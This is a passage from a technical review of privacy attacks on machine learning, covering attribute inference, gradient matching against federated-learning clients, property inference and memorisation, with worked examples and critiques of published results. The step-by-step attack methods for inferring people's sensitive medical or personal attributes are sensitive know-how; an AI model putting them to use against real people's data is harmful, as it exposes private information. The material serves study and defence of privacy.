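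Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the server uses ATM, but this attacker did worse than the one who doesn't. Extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker, so they probably did not test the strongest attack against ATM. ATM can also exclude honest clients, because it drops a fixed number of updates in every round. A hospital with unusual patients may often have its update dropped. The server also has to see individual updates to compare them, which gives it the access that FedMIA exploits.

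### Noticing interference

A server can instead check whether clients are using the model it sent them. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) proposes a test for federations of organisations with a trusted server. In each round, the server sends every client a new batch of 16 records. Each client computes the gradient on this batch and returns a compact fingerprint of the gradient. If a client has altered the model, its fingerprint should not match the server's.

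The fingerprint divides the gradient into blocks. Because honest computers can produce slightly different gradients, the server flags a client only if more than 5% of the blocks differ. Honest computers differed in at most 3.2% of blocks, while one active attack changed 89%. The audit caught every instance of two kinds of active attack, with no false alarms, in federations of up to 50 clients. Clients have to compute the fingerprint on an ordinary processor because graphics processors sometimes changed as many blocks as an attack did.

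A participant can evade the audit by answering the test with an untouched copy of the model while tampering with another. The test also can't identify the motive for tampering. Its classification rule labelled 15 of 16 detected attempts to extract data as attempts to damage the model.

Passive attackers return correct fingerprints, so Kuehne-Schlinkert also tried to detect them by how long they take to respond. An inference attack takes extra time to run. Comparing clients' response times with one another worked only when network delays were steady, and otherwise flagged honest clients. Comparing each client's response times with its own earlier ones produced no false alarms but missed an attacker who had run the attack from the start.

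None of this protects clients from a dishonest server. Clients that can communicate could compare the global models they receive, since in ordinary federated averaging they all get the same one. A client on its own has less evidence, but it can track the model's loss on records it has kept out of training. In El Mestari and colleagues' experiment, isolation widened the generalisation gap so much that a client could notice the change if it knew what gap to expect.

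## Inferring sensitive attributes from a trained model

An attacker who lacks one value in a person's record can try each possible value and see which best fits the model's behaviour. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced this attack in 2014, against a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. According to *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), the attack could identify patients' genetic markers using only the model's outputs.

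The attacker needs the rest of the record and the true outcome, in this case the dose the patient actually takes. As Yeom and colleagues describe it, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker completes the record with each candidate value and queries the model with each version.
2. The attacker subtracts each prediction from the true outcome to get an error.
3. The attacker estimates how likely each error is, for example by assuming a normal distribution with the model's published standard error.
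4. The attacker multiplies each likelihood by the share of the population with that value, and chooses the value with the largest product.

Suppose 30% of patients carry a gene variant that lowers the dose they need. A patient takes 30 mg a week, and the model predicts 28 mg with the variant and 38 mg without it, with a standard error of 5 mg. The errors are +2 and −8, and their relative likelihoods are 0.92 and 0.28. Multiplying these by the shares of patients with and without the variant, 0.3 and 0.7, gives 0.28 and 0.19. The attacker concludes that the patient carries the variant, with an estimated probability of 59%, up from 30% without the model. If only 10% of patients carried the variant, the attacker would reach the opposite conclusion from the same errors.

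The attack would work just as well on a patient outside the training data if the model predicted new patients' doses equally accurately.

### Using confidence scores

Fredrikson and colleagues extended the attack to classifiers in 2015, but their version still relied on how common each value was. When one value is much more common than the others, it chooses that value for nearly everyone. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, replaced this weighting with the model's confidence scores. The attacker knows the correct class and applies one of three rules:

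- If only one candidate value makes the model predict the correct class, choose that value.
- If several do, choose the one that gives the highest confidence.
- If none does, choose the one that gives the lowest confidence in the wrong answer.

The attacker expects the model to do best on the version of the record it trained on. Mehnaz and colleagues also developed a label-only attack, which needs no confidence scores. The attacker collects the records for which only one value of the sensitive attribute leads the model to predict the correct class, trains a second model on them to predict the attribute, and applies it to everyone.

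The table gives results for the confidence-score attack on two decision trees. One predicts how happy people are in their marriages, and the attacker wants to know who watched an X-rated film in the past year. The other predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker wants to know who is married.

| Attribute | People who have it | Precision | Share of them found | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common value |
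|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched an X-rated film | 19.8% | 25.4% | 49.4% | 61.3% | 80.2% |
| Married | 48.0% | 86.0% | 45.4% | 70.3% | 52.0% |

The film result is only slightly better than picking people at random. The marriage result looks much stronger, and Mehnaz and colleagues conclude that releasing the income model gives an attacker a significant advantage.

However, the attacker already knows each person's income class, and high earners in this dataset are usually married. The published counts show that someone who called every high earner married and everyone else single would be right 70.1% of the time without querying the model. The label-only attack on a neural network produced the same totals as this rule. It labelled 8,773 people as married, which is the number of high earners, and was right about 7,565 of them. The attacks worked equally well on people outside the training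 data.

Mehnaz and colleagues may have found real memorisation in a much smaller test. They trained a decision tree on 331 people's survey answers to predict how they like their steak. Their confidence-score attack identified which of four age groups a person belonged to 47.1% of the time, compared with 28.1% for always guessing the most common group. For 75 people, the tree predicted their steak preference correctly when given only one of the four age groups, and the label-only attack inferred the right age group for 72 of them.

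The tree reproduced 96% of the steak preferences it had trained on. Age and a few other answers are unlikely to predict taste in steak that accurately, so the tree had probably memorised individuals. But because the dataset was so small, the researchers held nobody out of training, so they could not compare members with non-members.

### What overfitting adds

Yeom and colleagues make this comparison part of their definition. An attack's attribute advantage is its accuracy on members minus its accuracy on non-members.

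They analyse a simple case in which the attribute has two equally common values and the model predicts a number. The influence of the attribute, τ, is how far the prediction moves when the attribute switches from one value to the other. As in their membership analysis, the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_S (training records) and σ_D (new records). The attacker chooses the value that gives the smaller error, which is the wrong choice only when the model's true error exceeds τ ÷ 2 in the direction of the other value. The advantage is therefore

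½ × [erf(τ ÷ (2√2 × σ_S)) − erf(τ ÷ (2√2 × σ_D))]

Suppose σ_S is 1 and σ_D is 2.

| Influence (τ) | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.14 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

When influence is very small, the attribute barely changes the prediction, so the attacker does little better than guessing for everyone. The attacker is nearly always right about everyone when influence is very large, because even the bigger errors on new records rarely hide the attribute. Overfitting matters most between these extremes, and for these errors the advantage peaks at about 0.16, when influence is about 2.7. Without overfitting, σ_S equals σ_D and the advantage is zero at any influence.

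An attribute can therefore be at risk even when the advantage is zero. In the last row, an attacker can infer almost anyone's attribute, and leaving a person's record out of the training data would hardly protect them.

On the warfarin data, Yeom and colleagues inferred two genes and found that the attribute inference advantage grew as the model overfitted more, though it stayed below the membership advantage. They also attacked a model that predicted users' ratings of one film from which of 17,769 other films they had rated, but none of their attacks could effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film. A single film probably has little influence among so many, whereas the warfarin model used only eight characteristics. But they could not vary influence and overfitting separately on the film data, so the experiment did not test the theorem's prediction about influence.

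### Turning one attack into the other

An attacker with a good attribute attack can use it to infer membership. The attacker takes a complete record, hides the sensitive value, runs the attribute attack and answers "member" if the result matches the hidden value. With an influence of 2 in the table above, this method flags 84.1% of members and 69.1% of non-members, so the membership advantage is 0.15, the same as the attribute advantage.

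This reduction proves that if no membership attack on a model has any advantage, no attribute attack does either. It doesn't prove that people's attributes can't be inferred from such a model, since an attack that works equally well on people inside and outside the training data has no advantage.

An attacker can also use a membership test to infer a sensitive attribute. The attacker fills in the missing attribute with a random candidate value and runs the test on the completed record. If the test classifies the record as a member, the attacker reports that value, and otherwise gives no answer. The attack's attribute advantage is the test's membership advantage divided by the number of possible values.

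This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For example, a membership test might flag 83% of members and 50% of non-members. If the attribute has two values, the attacker picks the right one half the time, so the attack correctly reports it for about 41% of members and 25% of non-members. The advantage is 0.16, but a coin toss would be right for 50% of both groups. Some of the advantage comes from giving no answer for people who don't seem to be members. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition rewards an attacker for deliberately doing badly on non-members.

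A better version of the attack tries every possible value of the sensitive attribute and reports the most common one that passes the membership test. On the warfarin data, it had a larger advantage than Fredrikson and colleagues' direct attack.

### Telling a record from its near-copies

To reveal an attribute, a membership test must distinguish the true record from a copy that differs only in that attribute. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) calls this strong membership inference. The paper argues that ordinary membership tests succeed largely because most non-members are quite different from any training record.

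To check this, they ran five membership attacks and grouped the non-members by distance from the nearest training record. On location data, the attacks' AUC was close to 0.5 for the nearest non-members and rose with distance. The pattern was less clear on shopping histories, where few non-members were close to a training record.

They then built three attribute attacks that try every candidate value for the sensitive attribute and keep the one with the highest membership score. These attacks had a negligible advantage on classifiers, even highly overfitted ones. They did significantly better when the attacker only had to get close to the true values, and their advantage then grew with overfitting.

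Zhao and colleagues also present a proof that attribute inference is impossible without strong membership inference, provided that a record and its near-copies are about equally plausible in the population. However, an attacker who makes no guess about apparent non-members, as in Yeom and colleagues' reduction, can have an advantage without telling any near-copies apart. This attacker learns nothing about the attribute, so the exception is a flaw in how advantage is measured rather than a practical attack.

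The negative results come from shopping records with 599 yes-or-no entries each and location records with 467, where a single value matters little. These results don't rule out attacks on models with a few influential inputs, such as the warfarin model. Mehnaz and colleagues likewise consider attribute inference unrealistic when a dataset has many attributes.

### Could the attacker manage without the model?

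An attacker who has other people's complete records can train a separate model to predict a target's missing attribute from the known ones. Statisticians call this imputation and have long used it to fill gaps in surveys. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines whether attacks on a trained model reveal anything that imputation doesn't.

Jayaraman and Evans compare an attacker who has the model with one who does not. Yeom and colleagues instead compare members with non-members, and give the attacker the model in both cases. They considered a definition like Jayaraman and Evans' but preferred their own, because under the other definition a model that had only learned a general trend would count as leaking.

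Jayaraman and Evans implemented Mehnaz and colleagues' confidence-score attack and found that, in three of four tests, it was less accurate than always guessing the sensitive attribute's most common value.

Their main experiments gave the attacker a harder and more realistic task. From 10,000 training records, the attacker had to pick the 100 people most likely to have a particular minority value. One model predicted surgical procedures from Texas hospital records, and the attacker looked for Hispanic patients, who made up 28% of the total. The other predicted income from US census records, and the attacker looked for Asian people, who made up about 6%.

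Jayaraman and Evans also introduced an attack that requires the model's parameters. The attacker runs records whose sensitive value is known through the network and finds the ten neurons whose outputs correlate most strongly with that value. The attacker then scores each target by a weighted average of those neurons' outputs.

The table gives the percentage of the 100 picks that were correct when the attacker had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records from the same population. The combined attacks use a decision tree to merge the model's evidence with the imputation.

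| Attack | Hospital, 5,000 | Hospital, 500 | Hospital, 50 | Census, 5,000 | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Confidence scores | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Confidence scores and imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| Neurons | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| Neurons and imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

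Confidence scores alone were no better than picking at random, and adding them to imputation seldom made a clear difference. The neuron attack did no better than imputation when the attacker had 5,000 records, but it did far better than imputation when the attacker had few records.

Some of that lead may be due to a poor baseline. On the census data, imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50, and on the hospital data with 50 records it did worse than chance. A simpler statistical method might have made better use of so few records.

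In federated learning, every client can run the neuron attack because it receives the model's parameters. A client can also use its own records for imputation, but they may not resemble other clients' records. Jayaraman and Evans tested a similar situation by giving the attacker 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients. Imputation was right for 44% of its picks, the neuron attack for 49%, and a combined attack that multiplied their scores for 52%. The model was therefore of some use even to an attacker with thousands of records.

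### Records or populations

The neuron attack uses information from the model, but that information may be about the population rather than individual training records. To test this, Jayaraman and Evans looked at patients whom imputation rated unlikely to be Hispanic but the neuron attack rated very likely to be. An average run had 76 such patients, of whom 39 were Hispanic. When the researchers removed those 39 records and retrained the model, the attack still picked out 23 of the 39, along with 11 Hispanic patients it had not picked out before.

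For most of these patients, then, the attack didn't depend on their own records. The result for the other 16 is less clear, because retraining changes a network somewhat even when the data stay the same, and the experiment didn't include a network retrained with the records left in for comparison.

Training with differential privacy did not stop the attack either. With 5,000 known records, 49% of the neuron attack's picks on the hospital data were correct with or without the protection. On the census data, the share rose from 85% without it to 88% with it. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about a record, not about a population, so these results don't contradict its guarantee.

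Jayaraman and Evans don't conclude that inference from population patterns is harmless. Releasing the model adds no risk if the patterns are already public, but otherwise it can help an attacker infer things about people, whether or not they contributed data. People can keep their own records from leaking by withholding them, but this doesn't protect them from inference based on population patterns. To prevent that, the developer would have to limit access to the model or change what it learns.

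### Newer evidence

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that average results hide groups for whom the attacks work well. In Mehnaz and colleagues' earlier study, for example, the label-only attack on a neural network correctly inferred marital status for 85.9% of women but only 62.4% of men. (Since that attack's totals match the simple income rule, the difference probably reflects how well the rule fits each group.)

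Kabir and colleagues show how an attacker can find such groups without any complete records. The attacker queries the model with the same person marked first as married and then as single, and measures how much the model's confidence changes. Large changes across a group suggest that marital status and income are strongly correlated in that part of the training data. The attacker can then focus on that group, where the inferences are more reliable.

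They also question whether imputation is a fair baseline. They drew 19 training sets from the census data, with different correlations between marital status and income, and gave the imputation attacker the same set of ordinary census records each time. As the correlation became stronger, the attacks on the model improved but imputation did not, because its data lacked the stronger correlation.

This shows that a model can be worth attacking when the training population is unusual and the attacker has no data from it. A specialist clinic's patients might well be such a population. But the researchers created the differences by selecting records, so the experiment can't show how often real populations differ this much. A correlation across a large group would barely change if one person withdrew, so the result is evidence of leakage about populations rather than about individual records.

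Models that generate medical histories also raise the risk of sensitive attribute inference. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on coded hospital records. They took part of a patient's history, removed the codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had the model generate continuations. They counted a positive prediction if more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition.

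| Condition | AUC, demographics only | AUC, first 50 codes | Positive predictions, first 50 codes | Share of these that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

(Here the AUC is the probability that a patient with the condition ranks above one without it.)

Given only demographic details, the model made no positive predictions. An attacker who already has 50 codes from someone's medical history can learn more, but a correct prediction may come from ordinary medical reasoning. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which Tonekaboni and colleagues consider a reasonable inference.

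In another case, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old who had a history of falls and had been discharged soon after reaching the emergency department. Tonekaboni and colleagues found nothing in the patient's history that pointed to alcohol abuse and flagged the case as possible memorisation. But falls are common among people who drink heavily, so the model could have made the same prediction without training on this patient's record.

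## Inferring sensitive attributes from a client's updates

Every value in a client's records, including the sensitive ones, affects the client's update. An attacker, usually the server, who knows the rest of each record can therefore guess the sensitive values and check whether those guesses would have produced the update.

### Matching guesses to an update

In gradient matching, the attacker guesses a sensitive value for every record, computes the update that would result, and adjusts the guesses until that update points in the same direction as the real one. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, as in the cosine test for membership. With several rounds of updates, the attacker chooses the guesses that maximise

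cos(expected update, real update) in round 1 + the same in round 2 + …

Suppose a client has two records, and the model predicts an outcome y as a × x + b × s. The attacker knows x and y but not s, which is 0 or 1. If a and b both start at 0 and the loss is half the squared error, one step moves (a, b) in the direction of

y₁ × (x₁, s₁) + y₂ × (x₂, s₂)

The first record has x = 1 and y = 2, and the second has x = 2 and y = 1. The real update points along (4, 2).

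| Guess for s₁, s₂ | Expected direction | Cosine with the real update |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 0.894 |
| 0, 1 | (4, 1) | 0.976 |
| 1, 0 | (4, 2) | 1.000 |
| 1, 1 | (4, 3) | 0.984 |

The first person has the trait and the second does not. Two records allow only four combinations, but 20 allow more than a million. The attacker therefore gives each candidate value a probability and adjusts the probabilities in small steps, much as training adjusts a model's parameters.

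### Lyu and Chen's attack

An early gradient-matching attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, worked on batches of at most eight records. *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Lyu and Chen, 2021) tested an attack on clients that go through all their data before sending an update. The data were shopping histories (600 yes-or-no entries), location check-ins (446 entries) and DNA sequences (20 positions with four possible letters each). The attacker knew which records the client had and everything in them except one attribute.

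They also trained imputation models on public records, which shows how much of the attack's accuracy an attacker could get without the updates. The table gives the percentage of values that each method inferred correctly. The larger client had 1,000 records for shopping and DNA, and 300 for locations.

| Attribute | Imputation, 100 records | Matching, 100 records | Imputation, larger client | Matching, larger client |
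|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, item 130 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| Shopping, item 595 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 70.9 | 75.9 |
| Location 1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Location 69 | 58.0 | 95.0 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| DNA, position 7 | 31.0 | 52.0 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| DNA, position 17 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 28.3 | 33.5 |

Matching beat imputation on every attribute with 100 records. With 1,000 shopping histories, it did only slightly better than imputation on one item and five points better on the other.

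The DNA results are the clearest evidence of leakage from the records themselves, because imputation did little better than guessing among four letters. An older version of the attack, which matches updates by distance instead of angle, recovered every missing letter when the client had 50 sequences but did no better than imputation when the client had 1,000.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The server isolated the client, and the attacker knew how common each value was. The paper also reports the best result from five choices of which rounds to use, and a real attacker could not tell which choice was best. Isolation mattered little, though. With ten participants and ordinary averaging, matching still recovered 97% and 86% of the two shopping items from a client with 100 records.

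Batch size mattered more. In the main tests, each client took a single step on all its data. When the client instead used batches of eight, accuracy on the shopping items fell to 85% and 69%, no better than imputation. Accuracy on the two locations was still 98% and 90%, so the location results do show a leak under more realistic training.

This attack worked best early in training, unlike most membership attacks. It recovered 100% and 95% of the shopping values from an untrained model's first update, but 93% of each from the last five updates combined. Gradient matching therefore doesn't need an overfitted model. Lyu and Chen attribute the better early results to the larger gradients at that stage.

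A later version, *Practical Attribute Reconstruction Attack Against Federated Learning* (2022), uses the recovered values to infer the same attribute for people who are not in any client's training data. This inference is a form of imputation, with the clients' records as reference data.

### Why larger datasets make matching harder

Changing one guess changes only one term in the sum of a client's gradients. If the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, and a wrong guess replaces one of them with another orthogonal gradient, the cosine falls from 1 to 1 − 1/n for a client with n records, a drop of 0.02 with 50 records and 0.001 with 1,000. The real drop is usually smaller, because changing one of 600 entries barely changes a record's gradient. Random batching and drift during local training can easily hide such a small difference.

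The update may still contain the information, however. If a client takes one step on all its records, each record contributes one of two gradients, depending on its yes-or-no attribute, and the attacker can compute both. The update is a linear function of the unknown attributes, so if the model has more parameters than the client has records, the attacker can usually find them by solving a system of linear equations. Lyu and Chen's shopping model had about 90,000 parameters, so the attack's lower accuracy with 1,000 records is probably due more to the difficulty of the search than to a lack of information.

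Newer attacks support this view. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reconstructs 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from a single FedSGD update, without interfering with training. The result doesn't directly apply to federated averaging, where later steps depend on earlier ones and the equations are no longer linear.

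### Attacking the client's own best model

Gradient matching did poorly when the model predicted a number. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) tested it with four clients. It inferred the sensitive attribute correctly 71% of the time on a classification task, but only 50% of the time, the same as guessing, on a regression task once clients had more than 256 records.

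Their alternative, first posted in November 2024, has two steps. The attacker estimates the local optimum, the model that would have the lowest loss on the client's records alone, and then chooses the sensitive value that gives the smaller prediction error for each record. For linear regression with a yes-or-no attribute, they proved that

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E ÷ b²

Here E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records, and b is how much the prediction changes when the attribute switches. The attacker can be wrong about a record only if the model's error on it is at least b ÷ 2, which makes the squared error at least b² ÷ 4. Because the squared errors average E, at most 4E ÷ b² of the records can have errors that large. For example, if gender changes a predicted income by $10,000 and the typical error (the square root of E) is $2,000, the attack is right for at least 84% of the records.

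The local optimum has the smallest possible E. It is also more overfitted to the client than the global model, which has to fit every client's data. The local optimum can fit any quirk that lowers the loss on the client's own records, even if doing so makes predictions for other people worse.

#### Estimating the local optimum

In linear regression, a passive attacker can calculate the client's local optimum even if the client never reaches it. For example, a model might have one parameter, which local training always moves a fixed fraction of the way to the optimum. The client moves the parameter by 2 when it starts from 0, and by 1 when it starts from 4. Starting 4 units closer shortened the move by 1, so the fraction is a quarter and the optimum is 8. With d parameters, the attacker needs d + 1 exchanges. The calculation is exact if the client uses all its records in every step, and approximate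 if it uses smaller batches.

There is no such formula for neural networks. A passive attacker uses the last local model the client sent. An active server sends the client's own model back to it, slightly adjusted to speed up fitting, so the client keeps training towards its local optimum.

#### Results

Diana and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on three datasets. In the first, two clients held 1,339 medical insurance records between them, and the attacker inferred who smoked. The other two datasets contained census records, from which the attacker inferred gender. One had ten clients with records from Louisiana, and the other had 51 clients, each with records from one US region. The table gives accuracy over all clients' records.

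| Attack | Louisiana | 51 regions | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, gradient matching | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Passive, model-based | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Active for 50 rounds, gradient matching | 60.2% | 53.4% | 87.3% |
| Active for 10 rounds, model-based | 82.0% | 63.5% | 95.9% |
| Active for 50 rounds, model-based | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| True local optimum | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

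After 50 rounds, the active attack did about as well as one given the true local optimum. Clients with less data were more vulnerable, which Diana and colleagues attribute to easier overfitting.

The attacker must already know a lot, including every other attribute and the exact outcome for each record. The active attack also starts after normal training ends. Its settings came from 50 trials aimed at minimising the client's training loss, which a server can't measure without knowing the sensitive values. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* notes that clients can detect manipulation by inspecting the models they receive or their gradients, although the adjustments in this attack make a returned model harder to recognise.

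#### Records or patterns?

A model can have a small error on a client's records because it has memorised them or because it predicts well for everyone. The accuracy bound is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure leakage from individual records.

Most of the attack's success on the Medical dataset comes from a general pattern, presumably the large effect of smoking on medical charges. Diana and colleagues repeated the test on one client with differential privacy at ε = 1, and the passive attack was still right 94.2% of the time. At that setting, leaving out a person's record can multiply the attack's error rate on that person by at most about 2.7 (plus a negligible constant). Without each person's own record, the error rate could therefore have risen from 5.8% to at most about 16%, so at least 84% of the inferences would still have been right.

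For Louisiana, the researchers deliberately gave clients different patterns of gender and income. In five clients, about 90% of records were either men with above-median incomes or women with incomes at or below the median. The other five had the opposite pattern. An attacker who knew only which pattern a client had could correctly infer gender for about 90% of its records, compared with 75.3% for the passive attack and 94.3% for the active attack. Most of the attacks' accuracy could therefore come from learning one fact about the client's data as a whole.

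The result for the 51 regions is the most likely to reflect memorisation, because accuracy rose from 56% to 78% as the server pushed each client to fit its own data. But occupation and income can also help predict gender, and Diana and colleagues did not test imputation. Each client had set aside 10% of its records for validation, so comparing the attack's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the training records would have helped to separate the two explanations.

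In preliminary experiments on classifiers, gradient matching did better than the model-based attack. Diana and colleagues show that, in a linear model with two classes, the model-based attack reduces to a rule based on the label alone, such as predicting that every high earner is married. An earlier workshop paper by Driouich, Xu and colleagues, *A Novel Model-Based Attribute Inference Attack in Federated Learning*, had reported that a model-based attack worked well for both kinds of task.

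### Property inference

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about a dataset as a whole, such as whether it includes photographs of a particular person. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes the standard test, in which the attacker must tell which of two given shares of the training data a group makes up. If the smaller share is zero, the attacker is testing whether the group is present at all.

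*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced attacks that infer properties of participants' training data unrelated to the model's task. The attacker is a participant who has examples with and without the property. In each round, the attacker uses the current global model to compute gradients on batches of both kinds. The attacker trains a classifier on these labelled gradients, then applies it to other participants' updates.

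In the main test, two participants trained models on 13,233 photographs of faces, for tasks such as recognising gender or smiles. One participant, the attacker, tried to identify which of the other's batches showed people with a given trait, such as wearing sunglasses. Across 16 combinations of task and trait, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0, although the correlation between task and trait was never stronger than 0.16. The attack worked because the network's early layers grouped faces by traits the task didn't require.

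Half of the target's batches contained only photographs with the trait, which made the contrast unusually sharp. In a harder test, the attacker looked for a particular person in batches where half of the photographs showed other people. The AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. The attacker could also tell when someone's photographs entered and left the training data.

Overfitting was not necessary. When two participants trained a model to judge the sentiment of students' reviews, the attacker inferred the writers' gender with an AUC of 0.98 after two passes over the data, while the model was still improving on new reviews. (Text models also leak the words in a batch, which makes some properties easier to infer.)

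Adding participants weakened the attack. When participants shared a gradient after every batch, the attack's AUC was around 0.8 with 12 of them and fell further with more. Melis and colleagues also tested federated averaging with three and five participants, where one participant's data was mostly photographs of one person. The attack detected the photographs of two people but failed for two others.

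The updates leak information about the client's data, since population statistics can't explain the successful results. Knowing how common sunglasses are would not tell an attacker which of another participant's batches contain them, and the traits had little to do with the task. The leaked information isn't necessarily about one record, because many different photographs of people in sunglasses could have a similar effect on the updates.

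### When a client is one person

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers property inference a minor privacy risk in general, because it reveals a fact about a dataset rather than a person. It makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data describe only one or a few people. For example, if a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset may be an attribute of the owner.

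In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning* (2021), Feng, Hashemi and colleagues inferred speakers' gender from updates to a model that recognises emotions in speech. The attacker trained similar models on two public speech datasets, learned how men's and women's updates differ, and used those differences to infer gender from single updates from clients in a third dataset.

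On a dataset of 91 actors, each a separate client, the attack inferred gender correctly 70–87% of the time, depending on how the system encoded speech and on the training algorithm. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53% of the time. Accuracy was 79–97% on two other datasets, but these had only 10 and 12 speakers, so a few voices could have strongly affected the results.

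Almost all of the evidence of the sensitive attribute was in the first layer. An attack using the last layer alone scored only 54–63% on the 91 actors. Membership attacks show the opposite pattern, which makes sense if early layers respond to general characteristics of a voice or face rather than to individual records.

These results show a leak even though the attacker relies on a population-wide pattern. The attacker knew nothing about the speaker apart from the update, so could not have imputed the attribute from other information. If the speaker had not taken part, there would have been no update to analyse.

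*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) tested leakage of gender, age, accent, emotion and the speech disorder dysarthria in three larger speech models, and found that only some of these attributes leaked substantially. The differences depended partly on how the original model covered and represented each attribute. A server can also infer the mix of labels in a client's data from the client's last-layer gradients, as *Fed-Listing* (2026) showed for networks trained on graphs.

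Hiding who sent each update may not be enough to protect a client. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on updates after clients have added noise and a shuffler has removed the senders' identities. The attacker removes some of the noise, then infers broad properties of the underlying data and links updates from the same client across rounds. Updates with less noise are easier to link.

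## Records that leak from models that are not overfitted

The generalisation gap is an average, so a model can have a small gap and still depend heavily on a few of its training records. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a model has memorised a record's label:

memorisation = probability of a correct answer after training with the record − the same probability after training without it

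A memorisation score near 1 means that the model gets a record right only if it trained on that record. Feldman shows that the average score of the training records equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy.

Suppose a model has 10,000 training records and a gap of one percentage point between its training and test accuracy. Every record might have a memorisation of 0.01, which would be of little use to an attacker. But if 100 records had a memorisation of 1 and the rest 0, an attacker could tell from the model's top answer alone whether each of those 100 was in the training data.

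Confidence scores can reveal training records that don't affect the accuracy gap. Suppose training on a record raises the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.99. The model's top answer is right either way, so the record adds nothing to the accuracy gap, but an attacker who sees the score may still recognise the record as a member.

### Why learning rare cases can require memorisation

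Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Some rare ones have only one example in the training data.

When a training set contains only one example from a subpopulation, memorising it helps the model if similar records turn up later. With n training records, this improves accuracy noticeably if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, but hardly at all if it is far rarer. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm has to memorise the example in both to achieve the lowest possible error. Some people's records are therefore exposed even though memorising them does almost nothing for accuracy.

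Feldman gives an example with n = 50,000 training records and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error. A model that guesses their labels from ten equally common classes gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the roughly 15% error that even the best algorithm would have.

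The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial part of the data.
- The model can't work out the label of a lone example from the other records.
- Learning one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.
- The label in the training data is more likely to be right than any other label.

The theorem also shows that near-optimal accuracy can require memorisation, but a less accurate model that memorises less may still be good enough for its purpose.

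Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that image classifiers memorised some training examples that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test images. The classifiers also memorised outliers and mislabelled examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further support from language tasks, but cautions that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

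### Finding the exposed records

*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) searched for exposed records in models that were not overfitted. It argues that a record is vulnerable if its influence on the model is unique, even if weak. If another record would change the model in the same way, an attacker can't tell which of the two was in the training data.

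Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains reference models on other records from the same population.
2. The attacker runs each candidate record through these models and counts as neighbours any records that produce similar outputs in the last layer.
3. The attacker keeps only the candidates likely to have few or no neighbours in the target's training data.
4. For each remaining candidate, the attacker compares the target model's loss with the reference models' losses, and flags the record if the target's loss is unusually low.

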